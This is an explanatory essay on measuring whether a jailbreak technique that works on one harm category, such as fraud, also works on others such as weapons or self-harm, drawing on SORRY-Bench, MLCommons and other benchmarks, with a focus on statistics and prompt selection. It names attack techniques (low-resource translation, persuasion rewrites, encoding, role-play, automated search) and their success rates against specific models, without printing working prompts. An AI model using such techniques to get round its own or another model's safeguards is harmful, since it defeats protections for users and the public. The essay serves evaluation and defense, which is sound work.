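# Measuring whether a jailbreak technique that works on one kind of harm works on others

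## Jailbreak techniques, harm categories and the question of transfer

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to produce something it would normally refuse. Most jailbreaks use a reusable technique for disguising or reframing a harmful request. An attacker who has used a technique to get a model's help with fraud can try the same technique on requests about weapons, child sexual exploitation or self-harm. Evaluators can test whether it works about as well on those requests as it did on fraud, but most published success rates are not enough to determine this.

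Models refuse some requests because developers train them to. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) explain in *SORRY-Bench*, a test set for refusals, that developers first train a model on large amounts of text, then put it through a stage called alignment. This stage includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions and good responses, and preference optimization, which shifts the model toward responses that raters prefer. Among other things, the model learns during alignment to decline certain requests.

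Many companies supplement a model's safety training with monitors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes monitors that watch the exchange and catch harmful output before the user sees it. A company may build a monitor against only one class of misuse and rely on the model's own training for the others. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed which cyber harms it designed the monitors on Claude Fable 5 to stop and which it did not. The target model in a jailbreak test (the AI system under test) can therefore be a model alone or a model with its monitors switched on, and the two may behave quite differently from one kind of harm to the next.

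### How a test runs

A test starts with a base prompt, a harmful request in plain words. The evaluator then applies a prompt transformation, a fixed rule that rewrites any base prompt while keeping its harmful aim. Xie and colleagues used twenty transformations. Some change the writing style (slang, misspellings, a question in place of a command), and others add persuasion, encode or encrypt the text, or translate it. Evaluators also commonly set the request inside a role-play or ask for the answer in a structured format.

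Techniques differ in how much stays fixed when the harm category changes. Translation into a given language is the same operation whatever the request is about. A persuasive rewrite is less fixed, since another model usually has to compose a new appeal for each request. In other techniques, a program tries variants against a particular model until one works. The search procedure then stays the same from fraud to weapons, but the finished prompts may have little in common.

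The target model responds to the transformed prompt, and a judge, which may be a person or a program, decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of successes. The evaluator also sends the base prompts untransformed, to learn how often the model gives an unsafe response anyway. In symbols:

- ASR = unsafe responses to transformed prompts ÷ all responses to transformed prompts
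- Baseline rate = unsafe responses to base prompts ÷ all responses to base prompts
- Resilience Gap = ASR − baseline rate, in percentage points

The last of these terms comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks. Its jailbreak benchmark is the main source of public data by harm category. The first complete version, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026), reports results for eleven techniques and eleven harm categories on eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

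The baseline, meaning the success rate with no technique applied, can completely change how a result is read. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to Vicuna, an older open-weight model, and one of their automated judges counted 12 of the responses as successes. After the requests were translated into languages that are rare in training data, the same judge counted 3. An ASR of 6% would look like a weak attack on its own, but compared with the 24% baseline, translation made the model safer, at least by that judge's count. A cruder judge, which only looked for stock refusal phrases, scored the same translation attack on Vicuna at 100%.

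Evaluators also use different denominators for ASR. Some divide by the number of responses, while others divide by the number of requests and count a request as a success if the judge marks any of several responses to it as successful. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which reaches about 60% at 90 attempts. An evaluator who counted by request and allowed more attempts on fraud than on weapons would therefore report a higher ASR for fraud even if each attempt were equally likely to succeed on both.

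### The grid of techniques and harms

A harm category is a class of harmful outcome, such as weapons or self-harm. A technique is a way of reaching that outcome. Maple and colleagues treat the two as independent dimensions, since an evaluator can try one technique on every harm and many techniques on one harm. They form a grid with a row for each technique and a column for each harm category. The figures in this small example are invented and assume equal numbers of prompts in every cell.

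| ASR on one target model | Fraud | Weapons | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| Technique B | 30% | 35% | 32.5% |
| Column average | 45% | 20% | 32.5% |

Category transfer is the degree to which a technique's effect in some harm categories also appears in others. In the grid, it depends on how much the cells in a row differ. Techniques A and B have the same row average, but B works about equally well on both harms, while A works on fraud and nearly fails on weapons.

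The column averages don't help either. If A and B traded places, so that B was the one that stopped at weapons, every average in the table would stay the same. This matters for the MLCommons figures because Maple and colleagues publish totals by harm category, pooled over techniques and models, and totals by class of technique, pooled over harms and models, but not the results for each technique in each category. Their totals can show that attacks as a group have more effect in one category than in another, but not how well any single technique transfers between categories.

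Some studies have tested every technique on every harm category. Xie and colleagues wrote ten base prompts for each of 44 categories and applied twenty transformations to all 440, producing 8,800 transformed prompts that cover 880 combinations of transformation and category. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 techniques on 16 harm categories, also with ten questions per category, on eight models of the time. On GPT-4, translation into a language with little training data appeared to transfer well across categories, with an attack success rate above 50% in every category except privacy breaches.

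That is suggestive but weaker than it sounds, because "above 50%" covers everything from a bare majority to complete success. Models also hardly refused plain questions in some of the 16 categories. Averaged over the eight models, plain questions succeeded 86% of the time for political activities and 88% for impersonation, so a high success rate in those columns is little evidence that the translation helped. The grid has no column for crimes involving children, which Chu and colleagues left out as strictly forbidden.

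### Transfer between harms and transfer between models

In most of the literature on jailbreaks, "transfer" refers to whether an attack prompt developed on one model works on another, not whether a technique that works on one kind of harm works on others. Chu and colleagues tested transfer between models by sending prompts they had generated against Vicuna to seven other models. Their strongest technique, a random search, had an attack success rate of 88% on Llama 2 when it searched against Llama 2 directly. The prompts it found on Vicuna had a success rate of only 21% on Llama 2, but 99% on GPT-3.5. Maple and colleagues also note that attacks tuned to one model or model family do not always work on a wider set of models, and give this as one reason they could not always reproduce published success rates.

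Each target model has its own grid. Category transfer compares the cells along one row of a single grid, while model transfer compares the same cell, or the same row average, in two models' grids. Neither implies the other. For example, the translation attack succeeded across nearly all harm categories on GPT-4, with an average ASR of 76%, but averaged 18% on Vicuna and 1% on Google's PaLM 2. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to capability, since a model has to understand a language before it can give a harmful answer to a question in it. Saying only that the attack "does not transfer" would mislead readers about how widely it works across harm categories on GPT-4.

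The word "universal" can also mislead. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, uses "universal jailbreak" for an attack that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. This is closer to category transfer than the usual sense of "transfer" is, but the requests may all fall within one harm category. The institute's leading examples are for biological misuse. Such an attack gets answers to many different questions about biology, but this doesn't show whether it would work on requests about self-harm or fraud.

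The institute does have evidence that harm categories differ. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on its testing work, Davies describes a model that his team took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes to jailbreak for other harms. These times measure how long it took to find any attack that worked, and the attack may have been different in each case. Presumably the ten-minute attack did not work on biology, since the team would not otherwise have needed five hours. The times don't show whether the five-hour attack would also have worked on the other harms, though that is a natural guess. To measure transfer between categories, an evaluator has to try the same technique on different harms.

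### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know whether a jailbreak transfers across harms to decide what to patch first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a severity rating for jailbreaks, modeled on the one security engineers use for software flaws. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it would grade a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. Anthropic has drafted a severity framework too. If scope includes breadth across harms, someone has to measure that breadth. Outside researchers seldom do so in their reports, because someone who has broken a model on one kind of request typically has a handful of examples, all of that kind. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, writes that developers listen to such reports but contest their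 severity. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that yield output related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so if someone first finds a technique that works on fraud, whether it transfers to these weapons could decide whether they can claim a bounty.

Evaluators need to know whether jailbreaks transfer between harms because few of them can test every harm. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, launched a leaderboard that ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) covers chemical, biological and cyber attacks. As Maple and colleagues point out, it leaves out hate, self-harm and non-violent crime, which might matter most to a company launching a public chatbot. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does report each harm separately.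 For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it puts the chance of a jailbreak within one attempt at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. The two figures are close, but each pools many attacks, and developers probably guard against these two related harms in much the same way. It would be rash to assume that the figure for self-harm would be similar.

Regulators and buyers often get a single number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines five evaluations and covers self-harm, child safety, offensive cyber operations and weapons. The index is meant to help "users and decision-makers" choose between models. It also gives credit for answering harmless requests, which is sensible, since a model that refused everything would otherwise come first. But the single score then mixes results for several harms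 with a measure of helpfulness. MLCommons named policymakers and standards bodies among the intended users of an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark, but warned that the judge's error rates were not yet fit for high-stakes decisions.

Suppose each of these readers has to deal with technique A from the invented grid, which succeeds 60% of the time on fraud and 5% on weapons. A developer who knew only the average of 32.5% might rush to fix its weapons monitor, which already works fairly well, and neglect fraud. An evaluator who had tested only fraud and assumed transfer would overstate the danger on weapons twelvefold, while one who had tested only weapons would pass the model as robust. The regulator's number would depend on the mix of prompts, which it probably never sees. The same technique on the same model would succeed 49 times in 100 with 80 fraud prompts and 20 weapons prompts,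 but 16 times with the proportions reversed.

The two separate rates also don't show how often the target model gives unsafe responses without a jailbreak. Suppose it already did so for 55% of the fraud requests and none of the weapons requests. Technique A would then have added five percentage points in each category. Measured by ASR, the technique barely transfers from fraud to weapons, although its Resilience Gap is the same for both.

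## What a claim of transfer asserts

The claim that a jailbreak technique transfers across harms, such as from fraud to weapons, could mean at least four things. The technique might get at least one unsafe response in every harm category. It might raise the rate of unsafe responses in every category, or raise it by about the same amount in each. Or its effect in tested categories might predict its effect in an untested one. Each claim needs different evidence, and a technique can satisfy one but not another.

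Let b(c) be the baseline rate in category c and a(c) the ASR. The technique's effect in that category, the Resilience Gap, is d(c) = a(c) − b(c). Here a(c) and b(c) are the true rates, which a test can only estimate.

- Reach: x(c) ≥ 1 for every category c, where x(c) is the number of successes within a stated number of attempts
- Direction: d(c) > 0 for every category c
- Size: |d(c) − d(k)| ≤ m for every pair of categories c and k, where m is the largest difference that still counts as "similar"
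- Prediction: L ≤ d(new) ≤ U for an untested category, where the limits L and U come from the results in tested categories

Given the baselines assumed above, technique A has the same positive effect on fraud and weapons requests, so it meets the criteria for reach, direction and size. Two categories are too few to predict its effect on requests about self-harm.

### Evidence for and against each claim

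One success in each category confirms reach, but failures are harder to interpret. A technique that works on 10% of the requests in a category will fail on ten requests in a row about 35% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. After 24 straight failures, the number of requests MLCommons uses per category, that limit falls to about 12%. Model outputs are also partly random, so enough repetition will draw an unsafe response to many requests. A claim of reach therefore means very little unless it specifies a number of attempts, and an evaluator can refute it only for that number.

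A technique can draw unsafe responses across categories of harm and still lower the unsafe rate in some of them. The MLCommons results may contain an example, although they pool eleven techniques and eight models. Maple and colleagues found unsafe responses under attack in every category, at rates between 14.78% and 22.66%. The unsafe rate rose from the baseline in ten of the eleven categories, but for sexual content it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%.

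That fall is weak evidence against the claim that these attacks raise the unsafe rate in every category. The baseline for each category comes from 192 responses (24 base prompts on each of eight models), and for sexual content 39 of those were unsafe. If five fewer had been unsafe, the fall would have almost disappeared. Four more unsafe baseline responses about suicide and self-harm would have turned a rise of 1.99 points into a slight fall, so the direction of the effect is unsettled in both categories.

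To confirm direction, an evaluator needs a statistically significant rise in every category, which is hard to show when there are many. If the results are independent, a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real rise in any one category has only about a 9% chance of detecting rises in all eleven. A clear fall in a single category refutes the claim.

Effects can have the same direction but very different sizes. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data*, a paper on clinical trials, gives the example of tamoxifen, a drug that helps patients with either of two types of early breast cancer but helps one group more. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, make the same distinction for political science. They call a mechanism's external validity "exact" if identical experiments in different settings would find the same effect, and "sign-congruent"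 if they would find effects with the same sign. Exact validity implies sign-congruence, but not the reverse.

Effects that are only about the same size, rather than exactly the same, can differ in direction. For example, effects of −2 and +3 points are within five points of each other but have opposite signs. A technique that does nothing in any category also has a perfectly uniform effect. A claim of similar size is therefore of little use without the average effect.

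*Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* explains that finding no statistically significant difference between two categories means only that the test found no evidence of a difference, which often happens when a test is small. Evaluators can easily make the mistake of concluding from such a result that the technique works equally well on both. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better procedure. The researcher chooses the margin m in advance, then runs two tests, one to rule out a difference above m and the other to rule out a difference below −m. The researcher can call the effects similar only if both tests succeed.

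Showing that a technique's success rates are similar across categories takes far more data than most jailbreak studies have. If a technique succeeds on half of the ten requests tested in each of two categories, the evaluator cannot rule out a true difference of 35 points between the two success rates. Ruling out a difference of more than ten points, at the usual 5% error rate, would take at least 136 requests per category, even with identical observed rates. Refuting similarity can take much less data, since one pair of categories with a clearly larger difference is enough.

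Whether a technique's effects count as similar across categories also depends on the scale. If a technique raises the unsafe rate from 10% to 20% in one category and from 50% to 60% in another, it adds ten points in both, but it doubles the first rate and raises the second by only a fifth. In the MLCommons data, the success rates under attack differ by less than eight points across the eleven categories, while the Resilience Gaps differ by almost eighteen. With a margin of ten points, the attacks' effects would count as similar by success rate but dissimilar by Resilience Gap.

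Evaluators rely on the last claim, prediction, when they test a few harms and then describe a model's safety in general. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives a definition from medical statistics, in which researchers can generalize a trial's findings to a new population if they can estimate the effect there without running another trial. They may use the original trial and baseline information about the new population. For jailbreaks, an evaluator might measure how often the model answers plain self-harm requests, then use results on other harms to predict how much the technique would increase that rate.

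Such a forecast is usually given as a prediction interval. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* defines this as a range that contains the true effect in a new study, done under similar conditions, in 95% of cases. The forecast depends heavily on that similarity. According to *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, the new study has to be exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means that nobody has a reason in advance to expect its effect to be larger or smaller than theirs. Harm categories often won't meet this condition. If a developer has built a monitor for biological weapons but none for fraud, defamation or hate, consistent results on those three are a poor guide to results on biological weapons.

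An evaluator can test a prediction by publishing the interval's bounds, L and U, before trying the technique on categories left out of the calculation. One miss would not refute a 95% interval, but three misses in ten would be strong evidence against the method, since a sound method would miss at least that often only about 1% of the time. The interval also has to be narrow enough to be useful. A predicted change in the unsafe rate of between −10 and +70 points would seldom be wrong, but it would not help anyone decide whether to test self-harm.

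### What an attack success rate estimates

Claims about direction, size and prediction are claims about true rates, but an evaluator sees only the results for particular prompts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) set out the conditions that must hold to infer the true rates from those results. Their paper is mostly about comparing models and comparing techniques, but the framework also applies to harm categories.

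They begin with an imaginary clinical trial in which researchers randomly assign patients to a standard treatment or a new one. After three years, 40% of the first group and 65% of the second are alive. That difference is beyond dispute as a description of those patients. Saying that the new treatment improves survival in general requires an inference about a wider population of patients. Calling it "superior" also requires a value judgment, since side effects and cost might matter as much as survival.

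In statistical terms, the 65% is an estimate, and the survival rate in the wider population is the estimand, the exact quantity the researchers want to know. Similarly, if a jailbreak technique succeeds on 13 of 20 fraud requests, its ASR of 65% is an estimate. The estimand might be its success rate on all the fraud requests the evaluator cares about.

Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three parts: a success criterion s, which determines whether a response is unsafe; a goal distribution D, which determines what harmful requests are of interest and how often each occurs; and the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows and is able to do. In the simplest case, with one response to each request, the estimand is

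α = Pr[s(L(T(q)), q) = 1], with q drawn from D

Here q is a base prompt, T(q) is the transformed prompt and L(T(q)) is the target model's response. α is the probability that the response meets the success criterion when q is drawn at random from D. Changing the criterion, the distribution or the conditions changes what α measures, even if it is still called "attack success rate".

Chouldechova and colleagues then state two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of success rates. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be worth comparing. Two-year survival under a new drug and three-year survival under an old one do not meet this condition, and a larger trial would not fix the problem. They found much the same flaw in a published jailbreak comparison. Its researchers reported success rates of 89% for their own method and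 31% for a rival, but they gave their own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one response.

The other condition, measurement validity, is that the test measures the estimand. Evaluators have to use a list of prompts in place of the whole goal distribution D and a judge in place of a perfect success criterion s, and either can be a poor substitute. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for the category of political activities, which Chouldechova and colleagues checked against OpenAI's usage policy. Only one clearly asked for something the policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Many asked whether a model could do something, without giving it enough detail to do it. A high success rate on those prompts is therefore poor evidence that a technique, or a model, is dangerous in that category.

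A definition can be precise without being sensible. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that an evaluator could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus". A program could measure the rate of such responses perfectly, but that rate would have nothing to do with safety.

### Comparing one harm category with another

Chouldechova and colleagues discuss harm categories only briefly, in an appendix, and are skeptical of most comparisons between them. Evaluators have no principled way to make the prompts in two categories equally difficult, and often don't try. They may be giving the model the equivalent of a novice test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate. A difference in success rates could then come from the prompts, even if the model's safeguards were equally strong in both areas.

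In the notation above, fraud and weapons have separate goal distributions, D(fraud) and D(weapons), and therefore separate estimands. Chouldechova and colleagues give one case where comparing them is clearly reasonable, when each distribution matches the harmful requests that people actually send to a deployed system. A higher rate for fraud would then mean that the system complies more often with fraud requests in real use, not that it is more vulnerable to fraud in some absolute sense. This standard seems right but hard to meet. Few outside evaluators can see what users send, and past requests may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker would ask for.

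Most benchmarks use selected prompts, and the selection determines what the rates mean. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public prompts and sent them to twelve models. In each category they kept prompts that drew unsafe responses from at least two models, ranked them by how many models responded safely, and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24 that were clear, direct and easy to transform. The rates therefore apply to requests that most models handle safely and a few do not. The categories were not equally difficult, even though the procedure was the same for each. The baseline rate was 1.56% for violent crimes and 20.31% for sexual content.

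Differences in prompt difficulty between harm categories are a serious problem for claims about the size of a technique's effect, but much less of a problem for claims about its direction. To find out whether a technique raises the unsafe rate on weapons, an evaluator compares transformed weapons prompts with the same prompts in plain words, so it doesn't matter whether the fraud prompts were easier. But claiming that the technique raises the rate by a similar amount on weapons and fraud requires comparing the two changes, and a harder set of prompts in either category could give a different answer.

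Other parts of the test are easier to equalize. Both categories need the same number of attempts per request, the same rule for turning several responses into one result, and the same version of the technique. If an evaluator tries five variants and reports the best one for fraud and the best one for weapons, the technique will look broader than any single variant is. Tuning a technique on a set of fraud requests and then scoring it on those same requests also gives fraud an advantage over every other category. Maple and colleagues avoided this by choosing each technique's settings on about 15 separate prompts, roughly one per category, and leaving those prompts out of the results.

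The success criterion is harder because harms differ in kind. A response about weapons is usually dangerous because of its instructions, whereas a hateful speech is harmful in itself, so an identical checklist would miss one or the other. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, evaluators need one definition of toxic speech for English and French but different procedures to detect it in each language. Comparing harm categories similarly requires a shared idea of how serious a response must be to count, with detailed rules suited to each harm. Whether a usable set of weapons instructions and a finished piece of hate speech meet the same bar is partly a value judgment that more data won't settle.

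Slough and Tyson call two studies harmonized if both make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. Without harmonization, a difference in results may come from the design of the studies, and standard statistical tests can't separate this from a real difference between settings. They also show that adding studies reduces random error but worsens the distortion from mismatched designs. Their work suggests that an evaluator who combined benchmarks for weapons, hate and self-harm, each with its own judge and attempt limit, would cover more harms but might learn less about transfer than someone who tested two categories in the same way.

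### What a single success can show

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) from these conditions when the aim is only to show that a failure exists. A red teamer who gets a model to give dangerous instructions has found a failure the developer should know about, and doesn't need a rate, a goal distribution or a second category to prove it.

Such an existence proof can support reach, but only in the categories where the red teamer succeeded. It can't establish direction, because the model may have answered the plain request just as readily, in which case the technique added nothing. Even if the model refused the plain request once, it might have answered on another try. One success also can't show whether the effect is similar in size elsewhere or what will happen in an untested category. Nguyen and colleagues note that a successful example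 demonstrates a vulnerability without showing how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

For some harms, a developer may only need to know whether the technique reaches them at all. One complete and accurate answer about a chemical weapon could do great damage even if the technique fails 99 times in 100, so a single success may justify a fix. A developer choosing between a fix for fraud and a fix for defamation would normally want the success rates. If a researcher has only a handful of successes on fraud, one success on weapons would be stronger evidence that the technique reaches other harms than fifty more on fraud.

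## Choosing harm categories and prompts, and transforming them alike

To compare a technique's effect on different harms, an evaluator has to choose harm categories, usually from a published taxonomy (a list of categories with definitions), and then choose base prompts within each category. Pollsters often sample in a similar way, choosing towns and then households in each town. An evaluator can't learn whether a technique works on self-harm by adding fraud prompts, just as a pollster can't learn about other towns by interviewing more households in the same ones.

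Researchers cannot sample harms at random, as a pollster samples towns, because no complete list of harms exists. They take their categories from earlier datasets, laws or companies' usage policies. If a technique works in all eleven categories of a benchmark, researchers who claim that it works more widely still have to argue that the untested harms resemble those eleven.

An evaluator who can run only 440 base prompts might test 44 categories with ten prompts each or eleven categories with forty each. Testing more categories shows more about how much the technique's effect varies between them, which helps predict its effect on an untested harm. But ten prompts per category are too few to tell whether the effect on fraud is about as large as the effect on weapons, so that comparison needs more prompts per category.

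Someone who can't test every category should pick ones that differ. Using results from 56 models, Xie and colleagues calculated how well a model's compliance with plain requests in one category predicts its compliance in another. Medical advice and legal advice had correlations below 0.5 with the rest, while requests for threats or political persuasion correlated more strongly with other categories. Testing two closely correlated categories probably adds less information than testing two weakly correlated ones. This is only a rough guide, though, because a jailbreak might still affect two categories differently even if models refuse plain requests in both equally often.

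### Where one category ends and another begins

Taxonomies divide harm very differently. Xie and colleagues' survey of earlier benchmarks lists seven main categories for HarmBench, a test set from 2024, including cybercrime, copyright violations and a catch-all called "general harm". AILuminate, the general safety benchmark from which MLCommons takes its jailbreak prompts, has twelve. Taxonomies also differ in where they put the three harms people most often ask about.

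| Taxonomy | Categories | Weapons | Sexual exploitation of children | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7 | Chemical and biological weapons, grouped with drugs | No main category | No main category |
| AILuminate | 12 | Own category (indiscriminate weapons) | Own category | Own category, with suicide |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | Guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons, grouped with drugs | Grouped with child trafficking, forced labor and abduction | Own category |

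An evaluator who reported results by HarmBench's main categories would have no figure for self-harm. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark omits one of AILuminate's twelve categories, specialized advice on matters such as law, medicine and finance. The AILuminate standard lets a model answer those questions fully if it adds a disclaimer, and Maple and colleagues reasoned that someone using a jailbreak will ignore disclaimers anyway. That seems right, and the omission also removes a category in which a successful attack would mean very little.

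Other lists start from rules. AIR-Bench, also from 2024, takes its categories from government regulations and company policies, and Chu and colleagues took their 16 from the usage policies of five large AI companies. A regulator or a company can use such results directly, because each category matches a rule it has to enforce. But rules vary and change. Xie and colleagues point out that hate speech can be a crime in Germany but often has constitutional protection in the United States. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since Chu and colleagues first published their study, so a response that broke the policy then might not break it now.

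Merging two harms into one category can make a technique's effect look more uniform than it is. Suppose a technique adds 40 percentage points to the unsafe-response rate for drug requests, 20 points for fraud and nothing for weapons. An evaluator who combines five drug prompts and five weapons prompts will measure an average effect of 20 points, the same as for fraud, and may conclude that the technique transfers perfectly from fraud to "drugs and weapons". With eight drug prompts and two weapons prompts, the merged effect would be 32 points, even though the technique still has no effect on weapons requests.

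This could easily happen with SORRY-Bench, where ten prompts have to cover drugs, guns, bombs, and biological and nuclear weapons. The category for crimes against children has the same problem. The only example Xie and colleagues print for it is about child labor, so a high success rate in that category would be poor evidence about sexual exploitation.

Broad categories can hide differences in how a model responds, at least for plain requests. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered most requests for advice on adult topics but refused every request to write sexually explicit content. OpenAI's published guidelines at the time allowed the advice and prohibited the explicit content. Combining both kinds of request in a single "sexual content" category would have produced an intermediate rate that was accurate for neither.

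Splitting categories can also mislead, because people like to count the categories in which a technique works. A technique that works on hate speech but not on fraud or weapons works in one category out of three. If the evaluator replaces hate speech with the five kinds of abusive speech in SORRY-Bench (personal insults, insults to social groups, threats, obscenity and defamation), the same technique might work in five categories out of seven. It would look much broader, though it would not work on any more serious harm than before.

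Harm categories probably have no correct level of detail. A sensible approach is to put two harms in separate categories if the developer might guard against them differently, to fix the list of categories before seeing any results, and to publish the results for each prompt so that others can regroup them.

Fixing the list in advance matters because removing a category can also change how uniform a technique looks. *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) explains that the impersonation category was dropped in March 2025 because its definition was ambiguous and most models more or less complied. Dropping one of 45 equally sized categories can move the overall average by only about two points, but it could affect measured transfer much more. If models already answer nearly every plain request for impersonation, no technique can raise the rate by much, so impersonation would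 have one of the smallest Resilience Gaps in the benchmark. Without it, the gaps would look more alike. An ambiguous definition is a good reason to drop a category, but high compliance is a result, and dropping categories because of their results biases the comparison.

### SORRY-Bench and the problem of balance

Xie and colleagues built SORRY-Bench in 2024 partly because earlier test sets covered harm categories unevenly. They used GPT-4 to sort the prompts from ten earlier datasets into their own categories, and four of them reviewed the prompts that did not fit, adding or dividing categories until all four were satisfied. Fraud, hacking, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented, and self-harm had about a third as many prompts as fraud. A study that borrowed prompts from those datasets would therefore have had much less evidence about self-harm than about fraud,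 and an average over all the prompts would have given fraud more weight.

Their remedy was to collect ten base prompts for every category, 440 in total. After half an hour of training, nine researchers each collected the prompts for about five categories. They could adapt prompts from the earlier datasets or write new ones. Their guidelines were to choose specific requests that a model could not answer safely. For example, a question about why humanity should survive would not qualify, because a model can answer it safely.

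This procedure equalizes the number of prompts, but not their difficulty. Each category had a single writer, so a difference between two categories could partly reflect a difference between writers. If one of the nine writers tended to make blunter requests, models might refuse more often in all five of that person's categories. Having several people contribute to every category would have been better, and would have required no more prompts and little more time.

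The sources of the prompts probably differ by category too. The researchers wrote new prompts where the old datasets had too few, so reused prompts are presumably more common for fraud than for self-harm. Developers may have trained their models on the older prompts, which have been public for longer. This problem is likely to be small, since only 26 of the 440 prompts are identical to earlier ones, although 75 share more than 80% of their words with an earlier prompt.

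Xie and colleagues phrased every base prompt as an instruction, because models can respond differently to the same request phrased as a question. Six of the eight models they tested complied less often with questions, by up to 13 percentage points. In an older collection, fraud prompts might be mostly instructions and self-harm prompts mostly questions, in which case some of the apparent difference between the harms would come from phrasing.

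SORRY-Bench, with 44 balanced categories and twenty transformations, seems well suited to measuring category transfer, but Xie and colleagues don't publish the effect of each transformation within each category, which is needed to measure it. They report each model's compliance by category only for plain prompts, and they report the effect of each transformation, for eight models, only as an average over all categories.

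An extreme average still limits what the rates in individual categories can be. GPT-4o complied with 30% of the plain requests, and with about 95% after they were rewritten using misrepresentation, one of five persuasion techniques. Only about 22 of the 440 rewritten requests failed. With ten requests per category, GPT-4o can have refused everything in at most two categories, and it must have complied with all ten requests in at least about twenty others. If the automated judge was right, misrepresentation worked on GPT-4o for nearly every kind of harm in the benchmark. The technique's Resilience Gap must still have varied a good deal across categories, because GPT-4o already answered far more plain requests in some than in others.

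Most of the averages are less informative about individual categories. For example, translation into Marathi raised the compliance of Llama 3 8B from 22% to 49%, which could reflect a modest rise in every category or a large rise in half of them and none in the rest.

Xie and colleagues have also released about 7,200 hand-labeled responses, covering 31 models and a range of transformations. About half are responses to plain prompts. The rest amount to roughly four responses for each combination of category and transformation, from a mixture of models, which is far too few to measure each transformation's effect in each category. But researchers can obtain the transformed prompts under a license, so someone with a current model and a suitable judge could run that analysis fairly cheaply.

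### How MLCommons chose its prompts

Maple and colleagues chose fewer categories and more prompts, with 24 prompts in each of eleven categories, or 264 in total. They sent these to eight open-weight models, selected mainly by number of downloads. Three had at most 31 billion parameters, and five were larger. They tried twelve techniques but analyzed only eleven because of a limitation in their automated judge. If they tried every technique on every prompt, each category has about 2,100 responses under attack. But these all come from the same 24 requests, so they are much less informative than responses to 2,100 different requests would be.

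The 24 prompts are not a random sample of the harm, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge. Their filter ranked highest the prompts on which exactly two of the twelve screening models responded unsafely and the other ten responded safely. Unsafe responses from two models suggest that a prompt can elicit harmful content and that the result is not a quirk of one model, while safe responses from most of the others mean there is safe behavior for a jailbreak to break.

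The filter removes requests at both extremes, including any that all twelve models refused, however dangerous. In a category like weapons, the refused requests may well be the ones that worry people most. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because well-guarded requests might be harder to jailbreak, but their unsafe-response rate also has more room to rise.

The screening can also select for the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe responses, and its errors were independent, about 12% of the prompts that all twelve models had handled safely would still receive two or more flags and pass. In a category where models almost never respond unsafely, such prompts could make up much of the pool. Every violent-crime prompt that passed had drawn responses flagged as unsafe from at least a sixth of the screening models, yet only 1.56% of responses to the plain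 prompts were unsafe in the main test. The judge's mistakes may help explain this gap, as may differences between the two sets of models.

In each category, two reviewers picked 24 of the 75 top-ranked candidates, choosing prompts that were short, direct, grammatically clear and easy to transform. Evaluators need prompts that stay intelligible after they are transformed, because a garbled prompt can't show whether a technique works. But these criteria favor requests that suit the techniques, possibly more in some categories than in others. A realistic request for a defamatory article has to include a target and an accusation, while a request about a weapon can be a single line, so selecting short prompts probably excludes more of the realistic requests about defamation.

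An evaluator could check how much prompt selection affects the comparison between categories by also testing a small random sample from each category, excluding only prompts that aren't harmful. If the technique's effects differ between categories by similar amounts in the random and selected sets, the selection has had little effect on the comparison. Reporting how many prompts each step removed from each category would also help, and would require no extra testing.

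### Base prompts that are not harmful

Chu and colleagues' 160 prompts have the opposite problem, because they include requests a model has no reason to refuse. Between 31% and 52% of the prompts, depending on the model, succeeded in plain words on the first attempt. In certain categories, such as adult content, the rate reached 80% to 94% on some models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts to check whether the models were really so unsafe, and found that several of those on adult content were ordinary questions, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work.

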